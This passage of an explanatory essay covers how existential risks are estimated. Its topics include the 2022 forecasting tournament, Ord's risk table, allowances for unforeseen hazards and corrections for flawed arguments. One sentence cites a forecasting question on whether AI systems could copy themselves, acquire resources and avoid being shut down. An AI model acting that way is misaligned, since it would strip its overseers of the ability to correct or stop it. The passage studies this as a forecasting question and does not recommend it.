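Participants estimated the risk from any cause as a separate question, and the superforecasters' 1% is about twice the sum of their figures for named causes. The two groups agreed almost exactly on natural causes, where geology and astronomy provide a record. Their estimate of 0.004% amounts to about 1 in 2 million a year, well below the upper limit that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues derived from how long humans have survived. Their estimates for AI and nuclear war differed by close to a factor of ten. The experts' agreement with the superforecasters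 on natural risks such as asteroids counts against the idea that experts exaggerate every danger.

The experts may still have been an unusual group. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that has promoted concern about existential risk. Participants had also seen seven earlier AI forecasts in the background material. Four of these were exactly 5%, which may have pulled answers towards that number.

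### How little the debate changed

According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers had hoped that combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill would produce agreement. The superforecasters' estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 0.5% to 0.38%, while the AI experts' estimate fell from 6% to 3%. The gap roughly halved, from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger warns that outside news could have caused some of the change.

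Some of the failure probably came from the format. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, former participants describe teams of mostly anonymous usernames. One recalls waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting his own reasoning by the time they came. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Karger read many of the discussions and found some excellent, but others reminded him of ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand.

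Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest a psychological explanation for the persistent disagreement among participants. If participants had weighed the evidence methodically, their views should have moved closer together over four months. The researchers think participants instead looked for support for what they already believed, because no result would embarrass them over a forecast for 2100. Consistent with this, those most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and they overestimated how worried other people would be.

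In the interview, Karger gives another possible explanation for the similar short-range forecasts. The start of an exponential curve looks much like a flat line, so people with opposite views of 2100 could sincerely expect the same things in 2024.

The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. Together they looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. Even the best of these questions would close the gap by only about one percentage point on average. One question was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said such a finding would raise their estimate to 1%, but they gave it only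 a 1% chance.

Karger thinks low-quality discussion can't explain this, because participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the project and came to understand each other's arguments. The two groups also agreed on more than their headline figures suggest. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI systems would outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. When FRI asked about the next thousand years, and counted extinction as well as disasters that halve the population and greatly reduce wellbeing, the concerned group gave a 40% chance and the sceptics 30%. Much of their dispute was therefore about how soon AI would become dangerous.

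### Checking the short-term forecasts

By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, counted individually. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated progress in AI. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual results on three standard tests of language models and in the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

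| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on all four. These results are far from independent, because the same rapid improvement in language models lies behind all of them. Multiplying the ratios as if they were independent would favour the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1, which greatly overstates the evidence. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, for example, captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.6 million from experts.

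Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of assuming that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not clearly beat extending the trend.

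FRI then compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk and found correlations close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried than the rest. Weighting participants by their short-term record, an approach similar to Cooke's method, would probably have produced much the same figures for 2100.

Forecasters would still disagree about extinction risk even if they agreed on the speed of AI progress. After the tournament, FRI asked participants to suppose that AI able to replace human labour cheaply arrives by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The superforecasters' estimate was still one-sixth of the experts' because they also doubted that such systems would kill nearly everyone. Teams that gave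 low estimates pointed to the difficulty of reaching millions of people in remote places, and none of the benchmark results is relevant to that difficulty.

### How the question changes the answer

FRI also surveyed several hundred members of the public. Their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fall between those of the superforecasters and the experts, and Karger initially thought that he could have surveyed random people online instead of running the tournament.

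The researchers then asked the same people again, this time for odds in the form "1 in X", and showed them eight or ten examples of events with known low probabilities, such as dying from a lightning strike. The median estimate fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI. These are 750,000 and 600,000 times lower than the first answers, and no event between the two surveys explains the drop.

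One reading is that the first answers were far too high. People rarely need to distinguish 1% from 0.001% in daily life, and someone who means "very unlikely" may choose 2% because it is near the bottom of the familiar scale. Karger asked his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, to estimate the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After he told her that the chance of dying from lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000.

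The examples may also have created a new bias. When FRI removed the least likely examples and asked again, several people chose the lowest probability still on the list. They may have meant "as unlikely as anything here", in which case neither of their answers was a real estimate.

When Karger gave the interview, FRI had not repeated the test with superforecasters or experts. Both groups are probably less suggestible than the public, because superforecasters practise with probabilities and many of the experts already had a view. But the effect was so large that a small fraction of it would still matter. If the change of format lowered the experts' 3% by a factor of only 30, it would become 0.1%, below the superforecasters' figure.

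### Whether the numbers should guide policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on any of these figures. In a 2024 essay, reissued in 2026, they consider three possible justifications for a probability and find that estimates of extinction from AI have none of them.

An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, but nobody has comparable cases for extinction caused by AI. Large asteroid impacts also lack recent cases, but astronomers can use a well-tested theory of how objects move and collide. No such theory describes how an advanced AI system would behave or how a society would respond to it. Estimates of AI extinction risk therefore depend on personal judgement, which people might reasonably trust if the forecaster had a good record on similar questions.

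Narayanan and Kapoor think this record can't exist for very unlikely events, and the way forecasts are scored supports them. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. Forecasting q when the true probability is p worsens the average score by (q − p)². Saying 60% when the true probability is 50% worsens it by 0.01, while saying 1% when the true probability is 0.1%, a tenfold exaggeration, worsens it by only 0.000081. A person could therefore exaggerate every small risk tenfold and still qualify as a superforecaster. Other scoring rules penalize such mistakes more heavily, but an assessor would still need hundreds of rare-event questions to detect them reliably.

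They also argue on political grounds that a democratic government owes people reasons they can examine when it restricts what they may do, and that an expert's unexplained estimate of 10% is not such a reason.

Karger replies that decision-makers rely on forecasts whether they say so or not. When legislators hold a hearing on AI and extinction, they assume the risk is large enough to deserve their time, and someone who disagrees can argue more easily with a stated number than with an unstated one. He compares the tournament with the surveys of inflation forecasts that economists have run since the 1960s. The comparison is too favorable to the tournament, because economists learn within months what inflation was and can stop listening to forecasters who are always wrong.

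The rest of his reply is harder to dismiss. Suppose a government could spend $1 billion on a safeguard that would cut by a tenth the chance of a disaster costing $100 trillion. The safeguard is worth its price if the probability p of the disaster satisfies

p × 0.1 × $100 trillion > $1 billion, which gives p > 1 in 10,000.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody has measured the risk, but that doesn't show it is small. A finance minister who refuses to pay because the probability is unknown acts as though it were below 1 in 10,000, which is also an estimate with no better evidence behind it.

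The superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% are both far above the threshold of 1 in 10,000, so their eightfold disagreement wouldn't affect this decision. When FRI asked how participants would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, both groups gave the largest share to AI, though they couldn't spend the money on anything other than existential risks. But the public's second answer, 1 in 30 million, is 3,000 times lower than the threshold. A minister considering this safeguard would learn more from finding out whether experts' answers also fall sharply when the format changes than from another debate between experts and superforecasters.

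## Adding up the risks and allowing for those not listed

After estimating the probability of each hazard, an assessor has to combine the estimates and decide how much to add for hazards not on the list. Ord did both in *The Precipice*. His table has nine named hazards, a line for other human-made dangers, and a line for unforeseen human-made dangers.

| Source of existential catastrophe | Chance in the next 100 years |
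|---|---|
| Unaligned AI (systems whose goals conflict with ours) | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic (human-made) risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Environmental damage of other kinds | 1 in 1,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
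| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |

Humanity gets through the century only if it survives every line of the table. If the lines are independent, the chance of that is the product of the separate chances of survival, and the total risk is

1 − 9/10 × (29/30)² × 49/50 × (999/1,000)³ × (9,999/10,000)² ≈ 0.178, or about 18%.

The last two lines are too small to affect the answer. The result is about 1 in 5.6, close to Ord's rounded total of 1 in 6.

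Adding the eleven figures gives 19%, but this counts a future with two catastrophes twice. The sum would be correct if each figure were the chance that its hazard destroys humanity's prospects before any other does, since only one hazard can be first. At the other extreme, if every other catastrophe occurred only in futures where AI also causes one, the total would be 10%, the largest single figure. However the hazards are connected, the total from these figures must be between 10% and 19%.

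The choice of lines matters more than the method of combining them:

| Lines included | Total risk |
|---|---|
| All eleven | 17.8% |
| All except the seven smallest | 17.6% |
| All except "unforeseen" | 15.0% |
| All except "unforeseen" and "other" | 13.3% |

The seven smallest risks on Ord's list, which include nuclear war, climate change and supervolcanoes, add up to about 0.3%. His allowance for hazards he could not name is ten times that.

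### How precise the figures are

Ord wrote that his figures should show the right order of magnitude and that each could easily be three times too high or too low. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, he added that he had usually rounded to the nearest factor of ten, and that none of the four large risks he reviewed had changed much since he made his estimates. He did not revise the figure for unforeseen risks.

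An error of a factor of three in the residual for unlisted risks alone would put the total anywhere from 16% to 23.5%. The same error in the AI estimate would put it anywhere from 12% to 36%, so the AI estimate is a larger source of uncertainty than the residual.

Michael Aird (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, found even a margin of error of a factor of three surprisingly precise. He suspected that uncertainty about the order of magnitude might remain after a decade of work, at least for hazards without the records and models that astronomers have for asteroids. He also pointed out that the larger estimates can be too high by much more than they can be too low, since a risk estimated at 1 in 30 could really be a hundred or a thousand times lower but can't be a hundred times higher. Some critics think that Ord's main figures are far too high.

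Aird was surprised by how large Ord's estimates for "other" and "unforeseen" risks were compared with the rest, though he had no firm view on what they should be. The "other" category covers dystopian regimes, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. If those five together account for a 1 in 50 risk, at least one must be several times more dangerous than nuclear war on Ord's figures, yet few researchers work on any of them.

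### Ord's reasons for 1 in 30

In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord's reason for not setting the residual lower was that people discovered most of the largest risks so recently. Someone living 50 or 100 years ago would have found it very difficult to name the main dangers of the coming century.

Ord said less about why his estimate for unforeseen hazards should not be higher. Arden Koehler, one of his interviewers, suggested that a century is short, and that unforeseen hazards would probably make up most of the risk over a million years. Ord thought that could be right. He added that there is a decent chance humanity will start managing these dangers properly within the century, which would reduce the risk from all causes, including unforeseen ones. This estimate therefore depends on the same assumption about how people will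 respond as the rest of his table.

Ord's allowance for unlisted hazards covers only human-made ones. Humanity's long survival is evidence that the risk from natural hazards, including unknown ones, is low, so he did not need a large allowance for them.

In *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks*, Michael Dickens (2020) argues that newer hazards tend to have higher probabilities in Ord's table. Natural hazards, which have always existed, have the smallest probabilities. Nuclear weapons and climate change, which people created in the last century or two, have larger ones, and technologies that are still developing have the largest. If the trend continues, the worst hazards may be ones nobody has discovered, though Dickens is at most 50% confident in the argument.

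He separates hazards that are already possible from those that need future technology. Nuclear winter was once an example of the first kind. Nuclear weapons existed from 1945, but scientists did not suggest until the early 1980s that a nuclear war could cool the whole planet. An undiscovered danger like that would raise the risk next year, whereas a danger from an invention fifty years away would raise it only later in the century.

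Dickens also considers a less alarming explanation of the trend, that new hazards may look worse because people have had less time to learn that they are unlikely. Ord accepts part of this, since he thinks people rely on precedent to confirm that a rate is low. Dickens doubts that this explains the whole trend, because nuclear powers have come close to war more than once.

The history of nuclear risk supports the less alarming explanation more than Ord allows. During the Cold War many people thought fallout could end humanity, but scientists later concluded that the fallout from even the largest arsenals of the period would not. Ord began his research expecting a higher figure for nuclear war. He ended with a 5% chance of a full-scale war this century and a 2% chance that such a war would destroy humanity's potential, which together give his estimate of 1 in 1,000. The first estimates for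 a newly discovered hazard are therefore a poor guide to how much danger undiscovered hazards add.

The size of the unforeseen risk also depends on how broad the named categories are. In a comment on Dickens's essay, Stefan Schubert suggested that Ord's categories may already cover most of the possible risks, even if they contain specific dangers that nobody has thought of. For example, an assessor could put mirror bacteria under "engineered pandemics" and leave the residual unchanged. If the category had been "engineered viruses", the same bacteria would have been an unforeseen hazard. Because a residual covers only what its list leaves out, two assessors can't compare their residuals without comparing their lists.

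Dickens tried to write a complete list but gave up after about a dozen categories, one of which was a worldwide loss of the desire to have children. Categories this broad cover many possibilities but give an assessor almost nothing to estimate.

### Two smaller residuals

The best-known figure for unforeseen hazards before Ord's comes from *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (2015), which Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong wrote for the Global Challenges Foundation. The report puts the chance that "unknown consequences" will end human life or cause a permanent collapse of civilisation in the next century at 0.1%, while Ord's figure is 33 times as high.

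Dickens's table of Pamlin and Armstrong's estimates lists synthetic biology and nanotechnology at 0.01% each, nuclear war and extreme climate change at 0.005% each, and pandemics, asteroids and supervolcanoes at much less. These seven risks add up to 0.03%, under a third of the allowance for unknown consequences. Pamlin and Armstrong put the AI risk between 0 and 10% and declined to give numbers for ecological catastrophe, global system collapse and bad global governance. The allowance for unknown consequences is therefore 77% of the quantified total if the AI risk is zero and 1% if it is 10%.

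Armstrong has said that putting the risk of extinction below 5% would be "wildly overconfident". The report's figures for hazards other than AI add up to about 0.13%, so nearly all of that 5% would have to come from AI or from the three hazards the report gives no figures for.

The argument for including a category for unlisted risks is that many dangers that each look absurdly unlikely can add up. The Vice website Broadly picked out some of the examples given, including a video game so addictive that players die rather than stop, and animals that experimenters make more intelligent than people. A thousand independent dangers, each with a one-in-a-million chance, would give a total risk of 0.1%. Reaching Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 would take about 34,000 of them.

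Pamlin and Armstrong's category mixes hazards that people have imagined and dismissed, such as the video game, with hazards that nobody has imagined. An assessor could at least list the first group and give each hazard a very small probability.

In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the superforecasters' medians for named causes of extinction add up to only about half of their 1% for any cause. The other half might seem to be their allowance for unforeseen hazards, which would provide another estimate.

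This would be a mistake, because medians do not add. Suppose three forecasters consider only AI and pandemics, and none of them believes in any other danger:

| | AI | Pandemics | Their own total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 10% | 0.1% | 10.1% |
| Second forecaster | 0.1% | 10% | 10.1% |
| Third forecaster | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Median | 0.1% | 0.1% | 10.1% |

The medians for the two causes add up to 0.2%, while the median total is 10.1%. This gap comes entirely from disagreement about which hazard is dangerous. The gap in the experts' figures is even harder to interpret, because different specialists answered for different hazards. To find out how much risk forecasters allow for unforeseen hazards, an organiser would have to ask each of them for that figure and check that it fits with their other answers.

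### What an old list would have missed

Ord suggests testing the method on the past by imagining that the scientific establishment of 1930 had listed the existential risks of the next hundred years. Physicists had not yet discovered fission, there were no electronic computers or genetic engineering, and few scientists took global warming seriously. The list would have omitted most of the hazards in his book.

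Ord's own figures can show how much this matters. His ten lines other than "unforeseen" add up to 15.7%. The share of this that the 1930 list would have missed depends on what counts as having foreseen a hazard:

| What the 1930 list gets credit for | Share of Ord's named risk missed |
|---|---|
| Natural disasters, natural disease and environmental damage | 99% |
| Those, plus germ warfare as an early form of engineered pandemics | 78% |
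| Those, plus machines that turn on people and atomic bombs | 13% |

Each of the more generous rows has some support. Governments had agreed to ban germ warfare in the Geneva Protocol of 1925. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) ends with robots having wiped out nearly all of humanity, and H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel. Scientists in 1930 would probably have left a play and a novel out of a risk assessment, but the ideas were already available.

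The starting date matters just as much. By Ord's dates, scientists were discussing AI in the 1950s, and in the 1960s they demonstrated genetic engineering and began to accept global warming. A well-informed assessor in 1970 could therefore have named every risk with a probability of at least 1 in 1,000, apart from parts of "other". Even without anything in "other", the list would have covered 87% of the risk. Ord's remark about people 50 years ago therefore seems too pessimistic, at least about what they could have known. The burst of discoveries between 1930 and 1970 may also have been unusual.

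An assessor can also miss most of the hazards without missing much of the risk. Most of the danger that Ord assigns to AI and engineered pandemics lies after 2030, when the 1930 assessor's century ends. For most of that century, nuclear war was the main hazard missing from the list. If the chance of a full-scale nuclear war during the period was 50%, ten times Ord's figure for the next century, and such a war had his 2% chance of destroying humanity's potential, the missing risk was about 1%. An assessor in 1930 who reserved 1 in 30 for unlisted hazards would then have reserved more than three times as much as needed, unless AI or biotechnology turns out to be a serious existential risk before 2030.

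This backtest is still good evidence for including the residual, because the 1930 assessor needed an allowance above zero for a hazard that soon became real. But the backtest gives little support for a figure as high as Ord's.

### Counting the kinds seen only once

Statisticians have a method for estimating how much a sample has missed. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is

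(number of kinds seen exactly once) / (total number of observations).

Suppose a naturalist has caught 200 moths, and 10 of the species appear only once in the collection. The chance that the next moth belongs to a new species is about 10/200, or 5%. This is because a moth picked at random from the collection has a 5% chance of belonging to a species not found among the other 199, and the next moth is in much the same position, provided the naturalist keeps catching moths in the same place and in the same way.

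For existential catastrophes, both numbers in the formula are zero, and 0/0 has no value. The review *Extinction of the human species* notes that extinction would require events that either have been very improbable historically or are unprecedented. An assessor could apply the formula to smaller disasters, but there are few of these as well. According to figures Ord gave 80,000 Hours, the Black Death killed between 5% and 14% of humanity, and the diseases Europeans carried to the Americas may have killed about 10%. If both count as "disease", no kind has been seen exactly once, and the chance that the next such disaster is of a new kind is 0%. If "plague" and "diseases carried by colonists" are separate kinds, each has been seen once, and the chance is 2/2, or 100%.

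More data would not fix the problem completely, because the formula assumes that future observations come from the same source as past ones. New technologies violate this assumption when they make new kinds of disaster possible. Even where the formula works, it estimates only the share of future disasters that will be of a new kind, not how many disasters there will be.

The method might be more useful for checking lists of hazards. Suppose 20 assessors each list five hazards without consulting anyone, and 8 of the 100 entries appear on only one list. About 8% of the entries on another assessor's list would then be new. A high figure would show that the search had stopped too early. A low figure would be less informative, because assessors who have read the same books will tend to write the same lists, and there may be hazards that nobody can yet imagine.

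### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, but it has no way to un-invent a technology.

The rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace derived in the 18th century, turns a run of safe draws into a probability. It starts from the assumption that every possible share of black balls, from none to all, is equally likely. After n safe draws, the chance that the next ball is black is

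1/(n + 2).

After 1,000 safe inventions, the chance that the next draw is a black ball is 1/1,002, or about 0.1%. After n safe inventions, the chance of drawing at least one black ball in the next m draws is m/(n + m + 1), so the next 1,000 inventions would carry a risk of about 50%.

Nobody knows whether humanity has made a thousand important inventions or a million, but the risk estimate depends mainly on how many the coming century brings relative to that total. If it brings as many as all of history so far, the risk for the century is 50% with either count. If it brings a tenth as many, the risk is about 9%.

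The starting assumption matters far more. The table gives the results of three different priors after 1,000 safe draws:

| Prior belief about the urn | Chance that the next ball is black | Chance of a black ball in the next 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Every share of black balls is equally likely | 1 in 1,002 | 50% |
| Shares near 0% and 100% are more likely (the Jeffreys prior, a common alternative) | 1 in 2,002 | 29% |
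| A 50% chance that there are no black balls, and otherwise every share is equally likely | 1 in 1 million | 0.05% |

The third assessor began by giving the urn an even chance of containing no black balls. Such an urn would always produce a thousand safe draws, so after seeing them this assessor is 99.9% sure that there are no black balls. The first assessor has seen the same draws but gave this possibility no weight. The two assessors' estimates of the risk from the next 1,000 inventions differ by a factor of about a thousand, and only more draws can show which is right.

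None of these priors is obviously right. Even the seemingly neutral assumption that every share is equally likely implies a 50% chance that the first invention would destroy civilisation. There is too little evidence to correct a bad choice of prior, and Ord told 80,000 Hours that the study of how to reason in such cases is at a very early stage.

The draws also differ from one another. A civilisation that can edit genes can make things that a civilisation with stone tools can't, so a thousand safe inventions in the past are weak evidence about the next thousand. Some black balls may be technologies already on a list of named hazards, such as advanced AI, so an assessor who adds the urn's risk to that list would count them twice.

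### When someone names a new hazard

Carpenter and colleagues point out that ordinary probability theory applies only to events that somebody can describe. An assessor can work around this by describing an unforeseen hazard only as "something not on this list". That makes the list complete, but it leaves open what to do when somebody discovers one of the unlisted hazards.

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø (2013) proposed a rule they call reverse Bayesianism. When a person becomes aware of a new possibility, the probabilities of the old ones fall to make room for it, but their ratios to one another stay the same. For example, an assessor might give nuclear war a 1% chance of ending humanity and natural pandemics 0.5%, then learn about mirror life and give it 1%. The assessor would multiply the earlier figures by 0.99, so nuclear war falls to 0.99% and pandemics to 0.495%. Nuclear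 war is still twice as likely as pandemics to end humanity, and the total risk rises from 1.5% to about 2.5%.

The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue that the rule is sometimes wrong, because learning about a new possibility can also be evidence about the old ones. For example, when scientists first heard of nuclear winter, they had reason to think nuclear war more likely to end humanity but no reason to change their minds about pandemics, so the ratio between the two probabilities should have changed.

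Neither account settles how much to reserve beforehand. In later work, Karni and Vierø allow for people who know they may be unaware of something and act on that belief, but they don't work out how strong the belief should be. Suppose a second assessor has the same figures for nuclear war and pandemics, and has also set aside 3% for unforeseen hazards. On learning about mirror life, this assessor has two consistent options. One is to move one percentage point out of the reserve, leaving the total at 4.5%. The other is to decide that the discovery shows the world is more dangerous than expected, and keep the full 3% in reserve.

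These theories do make it hard to defend a reserve of zero. If an assessor raises the total whenever someone names a serious new hazard, and expects people to name more, then the assessor expects the estimate to rise. A consistent forecaster would raise it now. By the same reasoning, the forecaster would also subtract any expected downward revisions, like the one Ord made for nuclear war, unless the present figures already allow for them.

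### The missing-branches experiment

The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people notice when a list is incomplete and put more into the category for everything else. They used fault trees for a car that won't start. One group saw a tree with six kinds of cause and a branch for "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees that lacked three of the six. Everyone estimated how many failures out of 100 belonged to each branch.

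| Branch | Full tree | First short tree | Second short tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26 | 43 | removed |
| Starting system | 20 | removed | 36 |
| Fuel system | 19 | 31 | removed |
| Ignition system | 14 | removed | 34 |
| Other engine problems | 8 | 12 | removed |
| Mischief or vandalism | 5 | removed | 7 |
| All other problems | 8 | 14 | 23 |
| What "all other problems" should have been | 8 | 47 | 61 |

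The last row is the full tree's figure for "all other problems" plus its figures for the removed branches. People with the first short tree should have put 47 failures in that category but put only 14, and those with the second should have put 61 but put only 23. Both groups assigned most of the missing failures to the branches they could still see. Experienced mechanics also failed to allow for what was missing.

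The researchers also found that a branch seemed more important when they split it in two, which could affect existential risk assessments. Aird identifies five kinds of AI catastrophe that Ord's single AI line might or might not include, ranging from systems that seek power to systems that obey a malicious owner. An assessor who gave each kind its own line would probably give AI a higher total and everything unlisted a smaller share, even with no new evidence.

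The experiment suggests that assessors who trust their instincts will reserve too little probability for unlisted hazards, but how much too little is unclear. The participants overlooked faults that many of them knew about, such as a broken starter, whereas nobody knows about an unforeseen existential hazard. They also knew that the car had failed to start, so the shares they gave to the causes had to add up to 100%. No existential catastrophe has happened, so the missing probability could belong to the outcome in which nothing goes wrong. Assessors who neglect missing hazards can therefore make the residual too small a share of the total risk even when that total is too high.

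### Whether to include a guess

Critics can fairly object that a residual is a guess with no evidence about any particular hazard behind it. Nobody can inspect the reasoning hazard by hazard, and an assessor who wants an alarming total can get one by raising the figure. Ord had argued that uncertainty about a hazard is often a reason for more concern. Koehler raised a related worry, that people should then worry most about whatever they understand least, starting with things they have never thought of. Ord agreed that some argument is needed to limit this. He could point to specific reasons for concern about AI, but there are none for a hazard that nobody has imagined.

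The usual reply is that leaving out the residual sets it to zero, which is also a guess, and a bad one. Zero would have been wrong in 1930, and an assessor who expects even one more serious hazard to be discovered can't consistently assume it. The reply applies to anyone who presents the sum of the named hazards as the total risk, but an assessor can avoid it by publishing the sum as "named hazards only" and saying that the true total is higher by an unknown amount.

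It is probably best to publish the total risk both with and without the residual for unlisted hazards. On Ord's estimates, the total is 15% for the hazards he could name and 18% with his residual of 1 in 30. Readers who reject that residual can then substitute their own. The residual does not affect how named hazards rank against one another, so readers comparing nuclear war with engineered pandemics can ignore it. It matters more to those deciding how much to spend on protection that would help against any hazard.

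The evidence does not narrow the figure much. Pamlin and Armstrong's 0.1% and Ord's 3.3% are both personal judgements, and the two estimates are not fully independent, because Armstrong and Ord worked at the same Oxford institute. The 1930 backtest suggests about 1%, with a generous allowance for the Cold War. For someone who accepts Ord's other figures, this uncertainty matters little, because the total is 15.1% with the smallest of the three residuals and 17.8% with the largest.

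The superforecasters' median estimates for named causes of extinction add up to about 0.5%. Adding Ord's residual would put the risk from unforeseen hazards at about seven times the risk from all the named ones together. His figure also covers catastrophes short of extinction, and a slightly longer period than theirs. An assessor who uses a residual from another assessment has to check that it measures the same outcome and is plausible alongside the other estimates.

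## Allowing for errors in the assessment itself

A residual covers unlisted hazards, but the estimate for a listed hazard can also be wrong because the reasoning behind it contains a mistake. Suppose a report gives a one-in-a-billion chance that an experiment will destroy the world. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that this is the chance of disaster assuming the report's argument is sound. Among a billion equally convincing arguments, many would contain a serious mistake.

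Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The report supplies only P(X | A), the one in a billion. Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound, and the risk of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 if it is. The total is

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001, or about one in a million.

This is a thousand times the stated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Lowering the report's own estimate from one in a billion to one in a trillion would therefore hardly change the total, while halving the chance of a mistake would nearly halve it.

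### Why the correction affects some estimates more than others

The total is a weighted average of the stated risk and the risk if the argument fails, so it lies between the two. The table uses the same assumptions about mistakes throughout and changes only the stated risk.

| Stated risk | Risk after allowing for a mistake | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 1,000 times higher |
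| 1 in a million | 1 in 500,000 | Twice as high |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | None |
| 10% | 9.99% | Slightly lower |

Allowing for error raises very low estimates most, because almost any other figure is higher, and it lowers very high estimates for the same reason. Suppose someone argues that a new technology has a 99% chance of ending humanity, but the argument has a 50% chance of being unsound, in which case the risk would be 2%. The total risk is then 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 2%, or about 50%. Ord and colleagues accept that the correction works in both directions, but concentrate on low estimates because people use those to show that something is safe.

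### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into theory, model and calculation to estimate how likely it is to be sound. For an asteroid, the theory might be Newton's law of gravity. The model applies that law to a particular asteroid, using its measured position and speed and a choice of which other bodies to include. The calculation derives a probability of impact from the model. The theory and model only have to be accurate enough for the purpose, so Newton's law is usually adequate even though Einstein improved on it.

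Write T and M for the theory and model being adequate, and C for the calculation being correct. If slips in the calculation are independent of the other two,

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C).

With invented values of 99.9%, 99% and 99%, the argument has a 97.9% chance of being sound, which leaves about a 1 in 50 chance that it is not.

Lord Kelvin's estimate of Earth's age was wrong because of a flaw in his theory. He calculated from the planet's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, over a hundred times too young. His theory left out the heat that radioactive decay generates underground, which nobody yet knew about. A calculation error destroyed NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999, when one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

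The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1 March 1954 is an example of model failure. Its designers at Los Alamos, expert physicists who knew how much depended on the answer, predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. The actual yield was 15 megatons, two and a half times the middle of that range. The designers understood the relevant physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

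Castle Bravo is remembered because it went wrong, so it can't show how often such work fails. To gauge that, Ord and colleagues look at error rates in other fields. Journals had retracted about 1 in 16,000 papers in a large medical database, and one study estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff got the dose wrong about 1% to 2% of the time. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors.

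All of this evidence dates from 2008 or earlier, and none of it concerns risk assessments. Most of the statistical errors came from rounding or copying, which seldom overturns a conclusion, while retraction counts leave out serious mistakes that nobody noticed. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw seems a reasonable starting point for a careful argument, and one in a million would be very hard to defend. Even one in a million might not be low enough. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, the physicist Adrian Kent called that chance of error "far from negligible" when the aim is to rule out a global catastrophe.

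### Mistakes in the Brookhaven safety papers

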